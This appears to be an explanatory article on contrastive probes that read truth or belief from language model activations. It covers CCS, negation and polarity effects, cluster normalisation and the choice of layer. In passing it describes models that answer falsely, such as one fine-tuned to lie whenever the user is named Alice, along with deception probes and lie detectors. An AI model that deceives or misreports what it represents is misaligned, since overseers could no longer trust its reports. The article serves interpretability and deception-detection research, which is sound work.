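# Contrastive probes for reading beliefs from language model activations, and how far they transfer between properties

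## What a contrastive probe is and what it would mean for it to read a belief

A contrastive probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, to estimate some property of the text being processed. Researchers train it on pairs of inputs that differ in that property and match as closely as possible in everything else. Truth has drawn the most interest. A statement and its negation cannot both be true, so researchers can test whether a probe identifies the true one from the model's activations. If it can, and if the difference it detects plays the right role in how the model works, the probe may reveal what the model treats as true without relying on its output. Whether either condition holds is contested. It is also unclear how well the method works for other properties, or how well a trained probe works on new material.

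### Activations, probes and pairs

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (sixty in Meta's LLaMA 30b). Each layer brings in information from earlier tokens and adds its result to a running sum for each token, called the residual stream. A token's vector at a given layer is called an activation. The model uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. For example, a good model given "Paris is in" puts most of the probability on "France".

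Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The sentences "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" therefore produce identical activations at "Paris" and at "is", and the activations start to differ only at the third word. The activation at "France" can hold information about the whole sentence, so probes usually take their input from the end of a statement.

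A linear probe turns an activation *h* into a score, *s* = *w* · *h* + *b*. The vector *w* is the probe's direction, and the score measures how far the activation lies along it, shifted by a constant *b*. A logistic function can convert the score to a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the statement is true. Fitting the probe means choosing *w* and *b* so that true statements score high and false ones low. Fitting doesn't change the model, and the probe takes only the activation as input, not the text.

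Pairs help because subtracting one score from the other removes the constant and anything that contributes equally to both activations, such as the fact that both sentences concern a European city. The difference between the scores is *w* · (*h*₁ − *h*₂). In the running example, the sentences still differ in two ways: one is true and the other false, and only one contains "not". Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) point out the same problem with their own pairs, which end in "Yes" and "No", in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, the paper that introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a way of fitting such probes without labels. A single pair cannot show which difference a probe is detecting. If we add "Paris is in Spain" and "Paris is not in Spain", where the sentence with "not" is true, a direction that ranks both pairs correctly cannot be detecting only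 the word "not".

The usual measure of how well a probe ranks statements is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. Suppose two true statements score 2.1 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.9 and −1.3. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. A value near 0 means that the probe separates the classes almost perfectly but scores the false statements higher. Since only the order counts, adding 5 to every score doesn't change the AUROC, but it would make a probe that calls everything above zero true much less accurate.

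### Why not simply ask

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argue that asking a model a question is not enough to find out what it believes. The model probably produces the sort of answer its training favoured, rather than looking up a stored judgment. That training typically includes adjusting the model towards answers that people rated highly, and people rate answers partly by whether they like hearing them. Training can also teach a model to answer wrongly in particular situations. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, cite a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. If that model told Alice that Paris is in Spain, its answer would reveal very little about how it represents Paris.

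The prompt can do the same. Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, expecting the model to answer that one wrongly too. The accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of a CCS probe on the same model's activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Cases like this make people want a probe, but the contrast comes from one model, since the prefix had little effect on most of the others they tried.

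Economists encourage human subjects to answer sincerely by paying them for accuracy. Under a suitable scoring rule, a person who wants money does best by reporting the probability she actually holds. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, observe that a language model cannot collect the payment and may not care about it. However, researchers can read every activation in a model and alter any of them, which is access nobody has to a human brain.

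There is now a stronger case for simply asking the best models what they believe, at least when they have no reason to mislead. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked a range of models 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden culprit in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then tested whether a single number per case, inferred from some of the answers, predicted the rest. For highly capable models it did, with a concordance index (a generalisation of AUROC) between 0.8 and 0.95, and the probabilities those models stated were fairly good measures of the inferred number. Weaker models did much worse. However, the number is inferred entirely from outputs,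 so a model that misreported in the same direction under all 16 wordings would look just as coherent. A probe would be most useful in that case.

### Four things a score could track

Suppose a probe gives "Paris is in France" a high score and "Paris is not in France" a low one. At least four properties could explain these scores: whether the statement is true, whether the model represents it as true, whether the model is about to assert it, and whether it is likely text. All four agree on the running example, so distinguishing them requires other examples on which they differ.

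What a model represents as true differs from the truth when the model is mistaken or out of date. If a country moves its capital after the model's training data end, an up-to-date atlas will list the new capital, while the model's activations presumably still encode the old one. A probe fitted on labels learns to predict those labels from whatever information the activations contain. On easy facts, where the model's representation matches the atlas, we can't tell whether the probe's score tracks the truth or the model's representation of it.

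What Alice's model represents differs from what it says, as in any model that stores the right answer but gives the wrong one. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that predicts the truth of test statements with 94% accuracy from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, and concludes that a model that answers wrongly may still have been able to tell what was right. That seems fair. But the classifier's success isn't enough to show that the model *determines* the truth at that layer, because an activation can contain information that the model doesn't use.

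Some probes are deliberately trained to predict what a model will say. *Reasoning Theater* (2026), whose title refers to "model beliefs", trains probes to predict the final answer that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 will give to a multiple-choice question. An attention probe, which learns which tokens to attend to, reached 88% accuracy. A linear probe reached only 32%, little better than the 28% of an attention probe trained on random labels. The 88% is a good result for predicting the model's answer. That answer is also the model's belief if the model answers with what it believes, but this kind of probe can't show whether it does.

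Likelihood is the easiest of the four to overlook. Shanahan's *Talking about Large Language Models* gives the example of a prompt saying that after the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to... The likely continuation is "the Shire", which doesn't exist. "Paris is not in Spain", on the other hand, is true, but hardly anyone writes it. A score that tracked how plausible the wording is could do very well on a list of ordinary facts and still be wrong on both of these examples.

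Even "what the model represents as true" is ambiguous, because a model may well also represent what most people think or what a character in the text thinks. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) concede that it is hard to separate a model's own supposed beliefs from commonly held ones. Smith and colleagues add that a prompt meant to make a model lie may instead change what it believes for the length of the conversation. In that case the model makes the false statement sincerely, and a probe that scores the statement as true has read the model's belief correctly.

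### What would make a representation a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for an internal representation, together with the probe that decodes it, to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each criterion to a different degree, and the more fully it meets them, the more sense it makes to treat it as a belief.

Accuracy means that the decoded beliefs are mostly true on topics where we would expect the model to be right, such as the location of Paris but not monetary policy. This is required because, if a model has beliefs at all, true ones should help explain why it performs so well. A probe that detects the word "not" would fail this requirement. It would give "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain" a probability near 1, and both negations a probability near 0. The probabilities of each statement and its negation would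 add up to one, as they should, but half of the probe's answers would be wrong.

To be coherent, a probe must give consistent verdicts on logically related statements and on rewordings of the same statement. If it classifies "Paris is in France" as true, it should classify "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should also handle conjunctions such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes built with a method due to Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell failed on negation. They rebuilt the method on LLaMA 30b, training small neural networks, rather than linear probes, on thousands of labelled statements, almost none of them negated. Depending on the layer, these probes classified scientific facts with 81% to 83% accuracy, but negated versions of such facts with only 37% to 41%, clearly below chance. A probe that ignored the "not" entirely would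 have scored about 18%, so these probes were somewhat sensitive to negation but far from handling it correctly. Adding the affirmative facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on negated facts to between 53% and 60%.

Uniformity requires that the same way of decoding work across subjects. A probe fails this criterion if it works for the relative size of numbers but not for the location of cities. It also fails if its direction flips between subjects, so that true statements about cities lie at one end and true statements about plants at the other. Such a probe might have an AUROC of 0.95 on cities and 0.05 on plants. It separates true from false statements in both domains, but nobody could use it to read a belief on a third subject without knowing which way the scale runs there. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this criterion is partly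 for the interpreter's benefit, since a model might track truth in a piecemeal way that no single direction captures and still, in a sense, have beliefs.

The use criterion requires that the model rely on the representation when it works out what to write. Researchers can test this by changing the activation along the probe's direction and watching the output. In one of their examples, a model chooses between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. If the direction matters, pushing the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity should make the model start to recommend the newspaper. If the advice stays the same however hard one pushes, the probe has probably found something that the model computes and then ignores, or a correlate of something it stores elsewhere. The test is harder to interpret for belief than for grammar. Switching "people" from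 plural to singular should change the next word from "are" to "is", but the expected effect of changing a belief depends on what the model is trying to achieve, since even a model trying to deceive would use true beliefs.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, have since tested all four criteria on current models, but the list may be incomplete. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that probes can distinguish belief from acceptance, which means treating a claim as settled for the purpose at hand. A defence lawyer, for example, may accept her client's innocence in court without believing it. Acceptance guides action and is reasonably coherent, so it could pass most of the tests above. Unlike belief, which depends on evidence, it shifts with the stakes and the setting. Detecting that difference requires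 varying the setting, and scoring a probe on a list of plain facts does not do so.

### Whether "belief" is the right word

Some philosophers think the vocabulary of belief doesn't fit language models. Shanahan argues that a bare language model only models which words are likely to follow which other words. It can capture the fact that "Burundi" tends to follow "the country to the south of Rwanda is" without knowing where Burundi is. An encyclopaedia contains the same information, but nobody thinks it has beliefs. In his view, the model has no access to a world that could show its sentences to be wrong, so its internal mechanisms cannot in themselves be sensitive to truth. He does not object to talking about beliefs as shorthand, and he allows that such talk becomes more apt as models gain tools, cameras or bodies.

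Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this argument relies on inferring how a system works from what its training rewarded. Natural selection rewarded reproduction, yet humans came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. Tracking the truth might likewise help a model predict text that people wrote about the world. They consider it an empirical question whether a given model does so, and accept that the answer may be no. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein go further and argue that language models meet conditions that several philosophical theories set for internal representation. Friedman and Duede reviewed the evidence in 2026 and found no consensus.

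The reply seems right but limited. We can't show from the training objective alone that a network has no internal state that varies with truth, and experiments can look for one. But finding such a state would not refute Shanahan on belief in the full sense, which for him requires a system to be answerable to the world and to revise its beliefs in light of evidence from it. Most work on probes doesn't need to settle that disagreement, because it needs only an operational notion of belief as an internal state that tracks truth, coheres across related statements, holds across domains and affects what the model does.

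### Three kinds of transfer

People can mean different things when they say that a contrastive probe "transfers", and evidence that it transfers in one sense may not be evidence that it transfers in another.

Saying that a contrastive probe transfers between properties may mean that its design carries over to a new property. To read politeness instead of truth, a researcher would write a courteous and a rude version of each of several hundred requests, collect the activations and fit a new direction without using the old one. Burns and colleagues note that their set-up needs only two mutually exclusive answers, so "Positive" and "Negative" can replace "Yes" and "No" for a film review. This is a smaller change than switching to politeness, because one of the two labels is correct for the review and the probe is still meant to identify the true answer.

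Transfer can also mean that a probe, fitted once and then frozen, works on another domain or even for another property. For example, a researcher might fit a probe on statements about cities and test it on statements about companies, or fit it on true and false statements and test it on lies. Levinstein and Herrmann's reconstruction included the less demanding test, transfer between domains, by testing each probe on a subject absent from its fitting data. Accuracy ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 97% on capitals, where a large overlap with the statements about cities helped. The same kind of probe failed on negated statements, so a probe that works on new subjects may still fail when the grammar changes.

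Finally, a frozen probe might keep working on the same statement when different text comes before it or when further training has changed the model. Schouten and colleagues fitted probes on statements standing alone, then applied them to the same kind of statement with premises in front. The scores responded to relevant premises, but often also to premises that should have made no difference.

Results of this last kind are the hardest to interpret, because the belief may have changed along with the surroundings. Herrmann and Levinstein distinguish two ways this can happen. A model can take in new information from the prompt for the length of one conversation, or training can change its weights permanently. If "This story takes place in Paris, Texas" comes before "Paris is in France", a lower score may be correct. After fine-tuning, a frozen probe could give the same lower score whether the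 model no longer represents the statement as true or still does but encodes the fact along a different direction.

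## Choosing the contrast pairs and the activations

The choice of contrast pairs strongly affects what a probe can learn. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes for truth, lying or deception, all of them linear, and they differ most in their training data. Anyone building a new probe has to choose what differs within each pair, remove irrelevant differences, and decide which activations to use. Mistakes at this stage are hard to notice later, because a probe that has learned the wrong thing can still score very well on more data of the same kind.

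### What differs within a pair

The two statements in a contrast pair always differ in wording as well as truth, because making a true sentence false requires changing at least one word. The type of pair determines what changes besides truth.

Burns and colleagues vary the answer to a question, as in "Is Paris in France? Yes" and "Is Paris in France? No". The difference between the words "Yes" and "No" is unwanted, but it is the same for every question and therefore fairly easy to remove. Likelihood is harder to deal with because the correct answer to an easy question is usually also the likelier next word, so a probe could track either.

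A negation pair, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", keeps the topic but makes one sentence longer. Negation can also make false statements more likely as text than true ones. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it. The correlation was 0.85 for affirmative statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. This reversal is useful because a probe that only detects likely text will fail on a dataset that contains both kinds of statement.

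In a changed-fact pair, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain", both sentences are affirmative but name different countries. If some countries appear mostly in true statements, a probe can do well just by learning their names. To prevent this, Marks and Tegmark drew each false country with a probability equal to its share of the true statements. They also left out city states and cities that share a name with another city on the list. These steps don't remove the association between a city and its country. "Paris" presumably appears near "France" far more often than near "Spain", and in affirmative pairs the true sentence always contains the more closely associated names.

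Researchers can also keep the statement the same and change the framing of the task, for example by telling the model to be honest in one version and deceptive in the other. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a deception pair that differs only in the persona set by the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. The rest of the text is the same, so any difference in the activations on that text must come from the persona. However, a probe might detect only that the prompt described a liar. The wording of the instructions also matters. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tries a range of honest and deceptive instruction pairs and chooses a different one for each of two models. If the statement is identical under both framings, its truth value is too, so the probe cannot learn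 truth from the pair and instead learns something closer to an instruction or an intention to mislead.

### Centring each side on its own mean

The "Yes" activations and the "No" activations initially form two separate clusters because the words differ. A method that looks for a clear split between the two sides could easily find this one. To remove it, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation and the average "No" activation from each "No" activation.

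To see why this works, suppose that each activation is a sum of separate contributions. For question *i*, the "Yes" and "No" versions have the activations

*h*⁺ᵢ = *c*ᵢ + *y* + *t*ᵢ*d*  and  *h*⁻ᵢ = *c*ᵢ + *n* − *t*ᵢ*d*

where *c*ᵢ is everything the two versions share, *y* and *n* are the contributions of the words "Yes" and "No", and *d* is the truth direction. The number *t*ᵢ is 1 if the right answer is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No". The difference between the two activations is (*y* − *n*) + 2*t*ᵢ*d*. The part in brackets is the same for every question, while the rest changes sign with the right answer. If half of the right answers are "Yes", the values of *t*ᵢ average to zero, and the averages of the two sides differ by exactly *y* − *n*. Centring each side on its own mean therefore leaves 2*t*ᵢ*d*. Subtracting one overall mean from every activation would achieve nothing here, since it would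 cancel in the difference and leave *y* − *n* where it was.

The argument requires that some right answers be "Yes" and others "No". If every right answer were "Yes", 2*d* would be constant across pairs, like *y* − *n*, and centring would remove the truth signal along with the effect of the word. The same would happen if a researcher put all the true statements on one side of the pairs and all the false ones on the other. Wording should determine which side a statement goes on, and each side should include both true and false statements. Burns and colleagues balance the labels in every dataset. They also use 8 to 13 prompt templates per dataset and centre each one separately, because a template can add its own constant.

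### The polarity problem

Centring removes the constant effect of a word, but "not" does more than add a constant. It reverses which country makes the sentence true:

| | Affirmed | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| Correct country | Paris is in France (true) | Paris is not in France (false) |
| Incorrect country | Paris is in Spain (false) | Paris is not in Spain (true) |

An affirmed sentence is true exactly when it names the correct country. A probe fitted only on affirmed sentences may therefore learn to detect whether the city and country match, and it would then rank negated sentences backwards. This may be why Levinstein and Herrmann found below-chance accuracy on negated facts.

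Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, separated the two possibilities by including negated statements in the fitting data. They took six sets of affirmative statements, on topics such as the locations of cities, Spanish vocabulary and the symbols of chemical elements, and made a negated version of each by inserting "not". They then approximated every activation as

*h* ≈ *m* + *t*(*g* + *pr*)

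Here *m* is the average activation for the statement's dataset, *t* is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector *g* is a general truth direction, which points from false to true whatever the polarity. The vector *r* is a polarity-sensitive direction, which points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones. In the grid, *t* times *p* is 1 when the country is correct and −1 when it isn't, so *r* reflects whether the country matches the city. The researchers know *t* and *p* for every statement, so they can fit both vectors with ordinary least squares.

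The formula also shows when a probe fitted only on affirmative statements will fail on negated ones. If the probe's direction runs from the average false activation to the average true one, it is parallel to *g* + *r*. True and false negated statements differ along *g* − *r*, so the gap between their scores is proportional to (*g* + *r*) · (*g* − *r*) = |*g*|² − |*r*|². The probe still ranks negated statements correctly if *g* is longer than *r*, does no better than chance if the two are equally long, and ranks them in reverse if *r* is longer.

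Bürger and colleagues tested this at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B. The general direction separated true from false statements of both polarities with an AUROC of 0.98. On topics left out of the fitting data, the polarity-sensitive direction had an AUROC near 1 for affirmative statements and near 0 for negated ones. A two-dimensional subspace closely matching these directions explained only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations, so a probe trained on carelessly chosen pairs could pick up plenty of other variation.

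They also built a classifier that combines the general truth direction with a separate direction for polarity, because affirmative and negated statements need slightly different thresholds. It reached 93.9% accuracy on unseen topics. Logistic regression on the same mixture of affirmative and negated statements reached 94.6%, which suggests that the mixture mattered more than the choice of classifier. But the combined classifier reached 93.8%, against 79% for logistic regression, on 104 unambiguous replies that the model gave in role-playing scenarios, some truthful and some lies.

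The length of *r* relative to *g* depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) repeated the analysis across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12 they explained about 33% each, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more. Probes fitted on affirmative statements behaved much as the formula predicts. Their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, and they began to rank those statements correctly in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing.

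This seems right, and it fits what Marks and Tegmark saw earlier in LLaMA-2-13B. In that model's early layers, affirmative and negated statements about cities separate in opposite directions. The two directions then become perpendicular, and in later layers they align. Bürger and colleagues found the two directions in models from several families, so the pattern is not unique to LLaMA3-8B. But they found it at only one layer in each model, which doesn't show that it persists across layers in any of them.

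Model size may matter too. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) hypothesizes that success on negated statements depends more on the model than on the probe. Marks and Tegmark's results are consistent with this, although they concern opposites instead of negations. Statements of the form "*x* is larger than *y*" and "*x* is smaller than *y*" separated along opposite directions in LLaMA-2-13B but along a common direction in LLaMA-2-70B. A later layer or a bigger model may therefore remove the polarity problem. But filling in the whole grid takes little work, and without the negated half a researcher cannot tell whether the problem is there.

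### Cluster normalisation

Some irrelevant features survive ordinary centring even though they are the same in both members of a pair. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, demonstrate this with a test that Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues devised. They turn each film review into a pair, with one member calling it positive and the other negative. Both members end with the same irrelevant word, such as "banana" for half of the reviews and "shed" for the other half. CCS probes on Mistral-7B averaged 53% accuracy on sentiment, barely above chance, and were much better at predicting which word had been added.

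Laurito and colleagues explain this by suggesting that a model may represent combinations of features, such as "positive" together with "banana", along their own directions. The difference between the two sides of a pair would then vary between pairs. It might be *y* − *n* + *k* for the "banana" reviews and *y* − *n* − *k* for the "shed" reviews. Centring over the whole dataset removes *y* − *n* but leaves *k* in one half and −*k* in the other. This is the kind of clean two-way split that unsupervised probes are designed to find.

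Cluster normalisation removes this leftover in four steps:

1. Average the two activations in each pair. The truth term has opposite signs in the two members, so it cancels, while the irrelevant word and everything else they share remain.
2. Group the averages with a clustering algorithm. Laurito and colleagues use HDBSCAN, which doesn't need to know the number of clusters in advance. In this test, the aim is to get the "banana" pairs into different clusters from the "shed" pairs.
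3. Within each cluster, centre the positive and the negative activations on their own means, and rescale each to unit variance.
4. Fit an unsupervised probe on the differences between the normalised activations.

For the test data they return to ordinary centring, since new examples may not belong to any of the clusters.

Cluster normalisation raised the accuracy of CCS on the random-word test to 77%. A simpler unsupervised method, which uses the direction of greatest variance in the pair differences, improved from 51% to 81%. Logistic regression, trained with labels, reached 94%, so the unsupervised probes still did not capture a good deal of the available information. In another test, each prompt included a fictional expert's randomly chosen opinion of the film. Cluster normalisation raised the accuracy of CCS from 56% to 77%, but that of the simpler method only from 68% to 69%. Results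 on five other models were broadly similar, although on Phi-2, a smaller model, cluster normalisation reduced accuracy on the opinion test.

Cluster normalisation can only help where a distraction divides the pairs into groups. Laurito and colleagues also tried three versions of a prompt about common misconceptions. CCS was 66% accurate with a plain prompt and 76% accurate with one that attributed the answers to a careful professor. Cluster normalisation barely changed these results, giving 65% and 76%. The wording of a given prompt is the same for every example, so it doesn't divide the pairs into groups. The prompt may also have changed what the model represents as the answer.

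Two further limits follow from the arithmetic. First, if every "banana" review were positive and every "shed" review negative, each cluster would have only one right answer, and centring within the cluster would remove the truth signal. Second, a confound largely cancels in the pair averages if it switches between the two members of a pair along with truth, as likelihood does when the correct answer is also the likelier word. Clustering therefore cannot detect it, and the probe may still learn it.

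### Choosing the token and the layer

To find where LLaMA-2-13B stores the truth of a statement, Marks and Tegmark used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. They gave the model two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Toronto is in Canada. This statement is:", and saved the activations. They then changed "Toronto" to "Chicago", ran the model again, replaced one activation at a time with its saved counterpart, and recorded how far the answer moved towards TRUE.

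Three places had a large effect: the name of the city, the end of the statement, and the end of the prompt. The activations at the city's name probably encode which city it is, and those at the end of the prompt encode the answer the model is about to give. This leaves the last word of the statement and the full stop as the natural places to look for the statement's truth. Marks and Tegmark chose the full stop because activations at the last word sometimes grouped by country, with statements ending in "China" together whether they were true or false. But the best position varies by dataset. LLaMA-2-70B gathered information about truth at the full stop for statements about cities but not for Spanish translations. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, got better results from the answer word than from the full stop after it for some datasets, and the reverse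 for others.

Long responses offer many more tokens to choose from. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) uses the last token of the response, on the grounds that the model has by then fully committed to being honest or deceptive. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares using the last token, the average over tokens, and each token separately, and chooses the average.

Whatever the position, comparisons should use the same token or check that the token makes no difference. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements, which end in a full stop, with prompts that began "Is the following correct?" and ended in "Answer:". Probes fitted under the two conditions had very different directions, nearly at right angles for simple facts in early and middle layers. To test whether the final token was the cause, they replaced the colon with a full stop, and the directions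 hardly changed. When they dropped the word "Answer", the directions became much like those for bare statements. The cue to answer, combined with the question, seems to have changed the direction, since the question alone did not.

No layer is best for every purpose. Bürger and colleagues chose theirs using the ratio of the distance between the average activations for true and false statements to the spread around those averages. Poulis and colleagues found that this ratio peaks at different layers for different tasks. Probes could classify simple facts about cities almost perfectly from early or middle layers, but could classify sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" only from much later ones. A high score on the fitting task doesn't guarantee that a layer is good, since some early-layer probes were near-perfect on affirmative statements but ranked negated ones backwards. Burns and colleagues used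 the last layer by default and sometimes got better results from middle layers. Laurito and colleagues used layer 24 of Mistral-7B, three quarters of the way through the model.

Trying every layer and keeping the best is reasonable, as long as the layer is chosen using separate data from the final test. If a probe that has learned nothing is tested at 32 layers on the same 200 statements, each accuracy will be close to 50%, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. If the results at different layers were independent, the best of the 32 would reach about 57% by chance. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, which makes this effect smaller, but trying several tokens and prompts makes it larger. When a paper reports the result for the best layer, as *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* does, it is worth checking which data were used to choose that layer.

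The usual remedy is to split the data into three sets: one for fitting the direction, one for choosing the layer and token, and one for the final test. All the statements about a given city should go into the same set, so that the probe's score isn't inflated by earlier exposure to that city. The set used to choose the layer and token should contain the kinds of variation the probe will have to handle. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* describes a search of this sort, which first finds the five layers with the highest average AUROC across domains, then compares probe types and token positions at those layers. The best layer was the same in the base and chat versions of every model family tested.

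Choosing a layer by probe accuracy requires labels, so a CCS probe tuned this way is not fully unsupervised, even though CCS fits its direction without labels. Burns and colleagues avoided this problem when choosing between the encoder, which processes the input, and the decoder, which produces the output, in models that have both. They generally took activations from whichever part gave CCS the lower training loss, which can be computed without labels.

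### Checking a pair

A researcher might pair the true statement "The city of Paris is in France." with the false statement "Marseille isn't in France!" and write several hundred more pairs in the same style. A better design would pair "The city of Paris is in France." with "The city of Paris is not in France." and add a companion pair, "The city of Paris is in Spain." and "The city of Paris is not in Spain." The table compares the two designs.

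| Check | Bad pair | Corrected pair |
|---|---|---|
| Is exactly one member true? | Yes | Yes |
| What else differs within the pair? | The city, the phrasing, the negation and the punctuation | Only the word "not" |
| Does that difference always go with truth? | Yes, every false statement is negated and ends in an exclamation mark | No, in the companion pair the sentence with "not" is true |
| Could a probe succeed by detecting likely text? | Probably, since the unusual sentences are the false ones | Much less easily, since "Paris is not in Spain" is unusual and true |
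| Does centring each side preserve the truth difference? | No, all the true statements are on one side | Yes, half of the statements on each side are true |
| Do both activations come from the same token? | No, one comes from a full stop and the other from an exclamation mark | Yes, both come from the full stop |
| Which data decide the layer and token? | The final test set | A separate set of cities, with affirmed and negated statements |

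## Fitting a direction to the pairs

The last step is to choose the probe's direction using the activations from the pairs. Some methods require labels for which member of each pair is true, while others use only the information about which two activations belong together. Researchers are particularly interested in methods without labels because these might work on questions whose answers nobody knows.

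In the formulas below, *x*⁺ and *x*⁻ are the activations for the "Yes" and "No" versions of the same question, after subtracting each side's mean.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

The CCS method of Burns and colleagues is the starting point for most later work. Its probe gives each activation the probability *p*(*x*) = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*), where σ is the logistic function. Fitting the probe means minimising the sum of two losses, averaged over the pairs. The consistency loss is

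[*p*(*x*⁺) + *p*(*x*⁻) − 1]²

which is zero when the probabilities of the two answers add up to one. A probe that gave everything a probability of 0.5 would satisfy this without having learned anything, so there is also a confidence loss:

min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

This is small when at least one answer has a probability near zero. A pair therefore counts as confident if both answers look false, but not if both look true. Schouten and Bloem treat the two cases alike by using a symmetric version from Farquhar and colleagues, which is the square of the smallest of *p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻), 1 − *p*(*x*⁺) and 1 − *p*(*x*⁻).

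Burns and colleagues search for the best *w* and *b* by gradient descent, since no formula gives them directly. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts both slightly to lower the loss. They run it from ten random starting points and keep the result with the lowest loss.

A small example shows which directions the losses favour. Suppose that activations had only two coordinates, and that the four centred pairs were:

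| Pair | *x*⁺ | *x*⁻ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (−1, 2) |
| 2 | (−1, −2) | (1, −2) |
| 3 | (1, −2) | (−1, −2) |
| 4 | (−1, 2) | (1, 2) |

The first coordinate has opposite signs in the two members of every pair, as truth should. The second is the same in both members, like the topic of a question, and it varies more. Set *b* to zero and try the direction (3, 0). The scores in pair 1 are 3 and −3, which become probabilities of 0.953 and 0.047. They add up to one, so the consistency loss is zero, and the symmetric confidence loss is 0.047², or about 0.002. With the direction (0, 3), both members of pair 1 score 6 and get a probability of 0.998, so the consistency loss is (1.995 − 1)², or 0.990. With (0, 0), every probability is 0.5. The other three pairs give the same losses as the first, so these are also the averages:

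| Direction | Probabilities in pair 1 | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0.953 and 0.047 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| (0, 3) | 0.998 and 0.998 | 0.990 | less than 0.001 | 0.990 |
| (0, 0) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The first axis has by far the lowest loss, even though the second has four times the variance. A longer vector such as (30, 0) would have an even lower loss, because it pushes the probabilities closer to 0 and 1, but it would give the same answers. The probe's answer is "Yes" if the average of *p*(*x*⁺) and 1 − *p*(*x*⁻) is above 0.5. That happens exactly when *w* · (*x*⁺ − *x*⁻) is positive, so the answer doesn't depend on the length of *w* or the constant *b*.

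Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense reasoning. It averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' zero-shot answers, given without worked examples. The zero-shot figure was 62.8% before a correction that made each model choose the two answers equally often. These averages exclude a sixth model, T0, because it was trained on nine of the ten datasets.

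The gain of four points varied between models. CCS improved on the corrected zero-shot answers by 12.7 points for T5 but did slightly worse for RoBERTa. Without T5, the average gain falls to just under two points. A more consistent benefit was that accuracy depended less on the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points instead of 6.1. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%, so CCS fell well short of the accuracy possible with a linear probe. CCS needed little data and sometimes did well after training on a single pair, although this varied widely between datasets.

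### Where labels come back in

In the example above, the direction (−3, 0) has the same loss as (3, 0). Reversing the direction replaces every probability *p* with 1 − *p*, which leaves the consistency loss and the symmetric confidence loss unchanged. CCS can therefore sort statements into two groups, but its loss does not indicate which group is true. Other methods without labels have the same problem, because they fit a direction along which the pairs differ in a certain way, and the pairs differ just as much along its reverse.

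The easiest solution is to label a few pairs and choose the sign that gets most of them right. If the probe is 75% accurate, a single labeled pair will give the wrong sign a quarter of the time, while a majority vote over eleven pairs will give it about 3% of the time. Burns and colleagues instead scored each test set under both signs and reported the higher accuracy. This is a reasonable way to test whether the two groups match true and false, but it uses one bit of information from the test labels.

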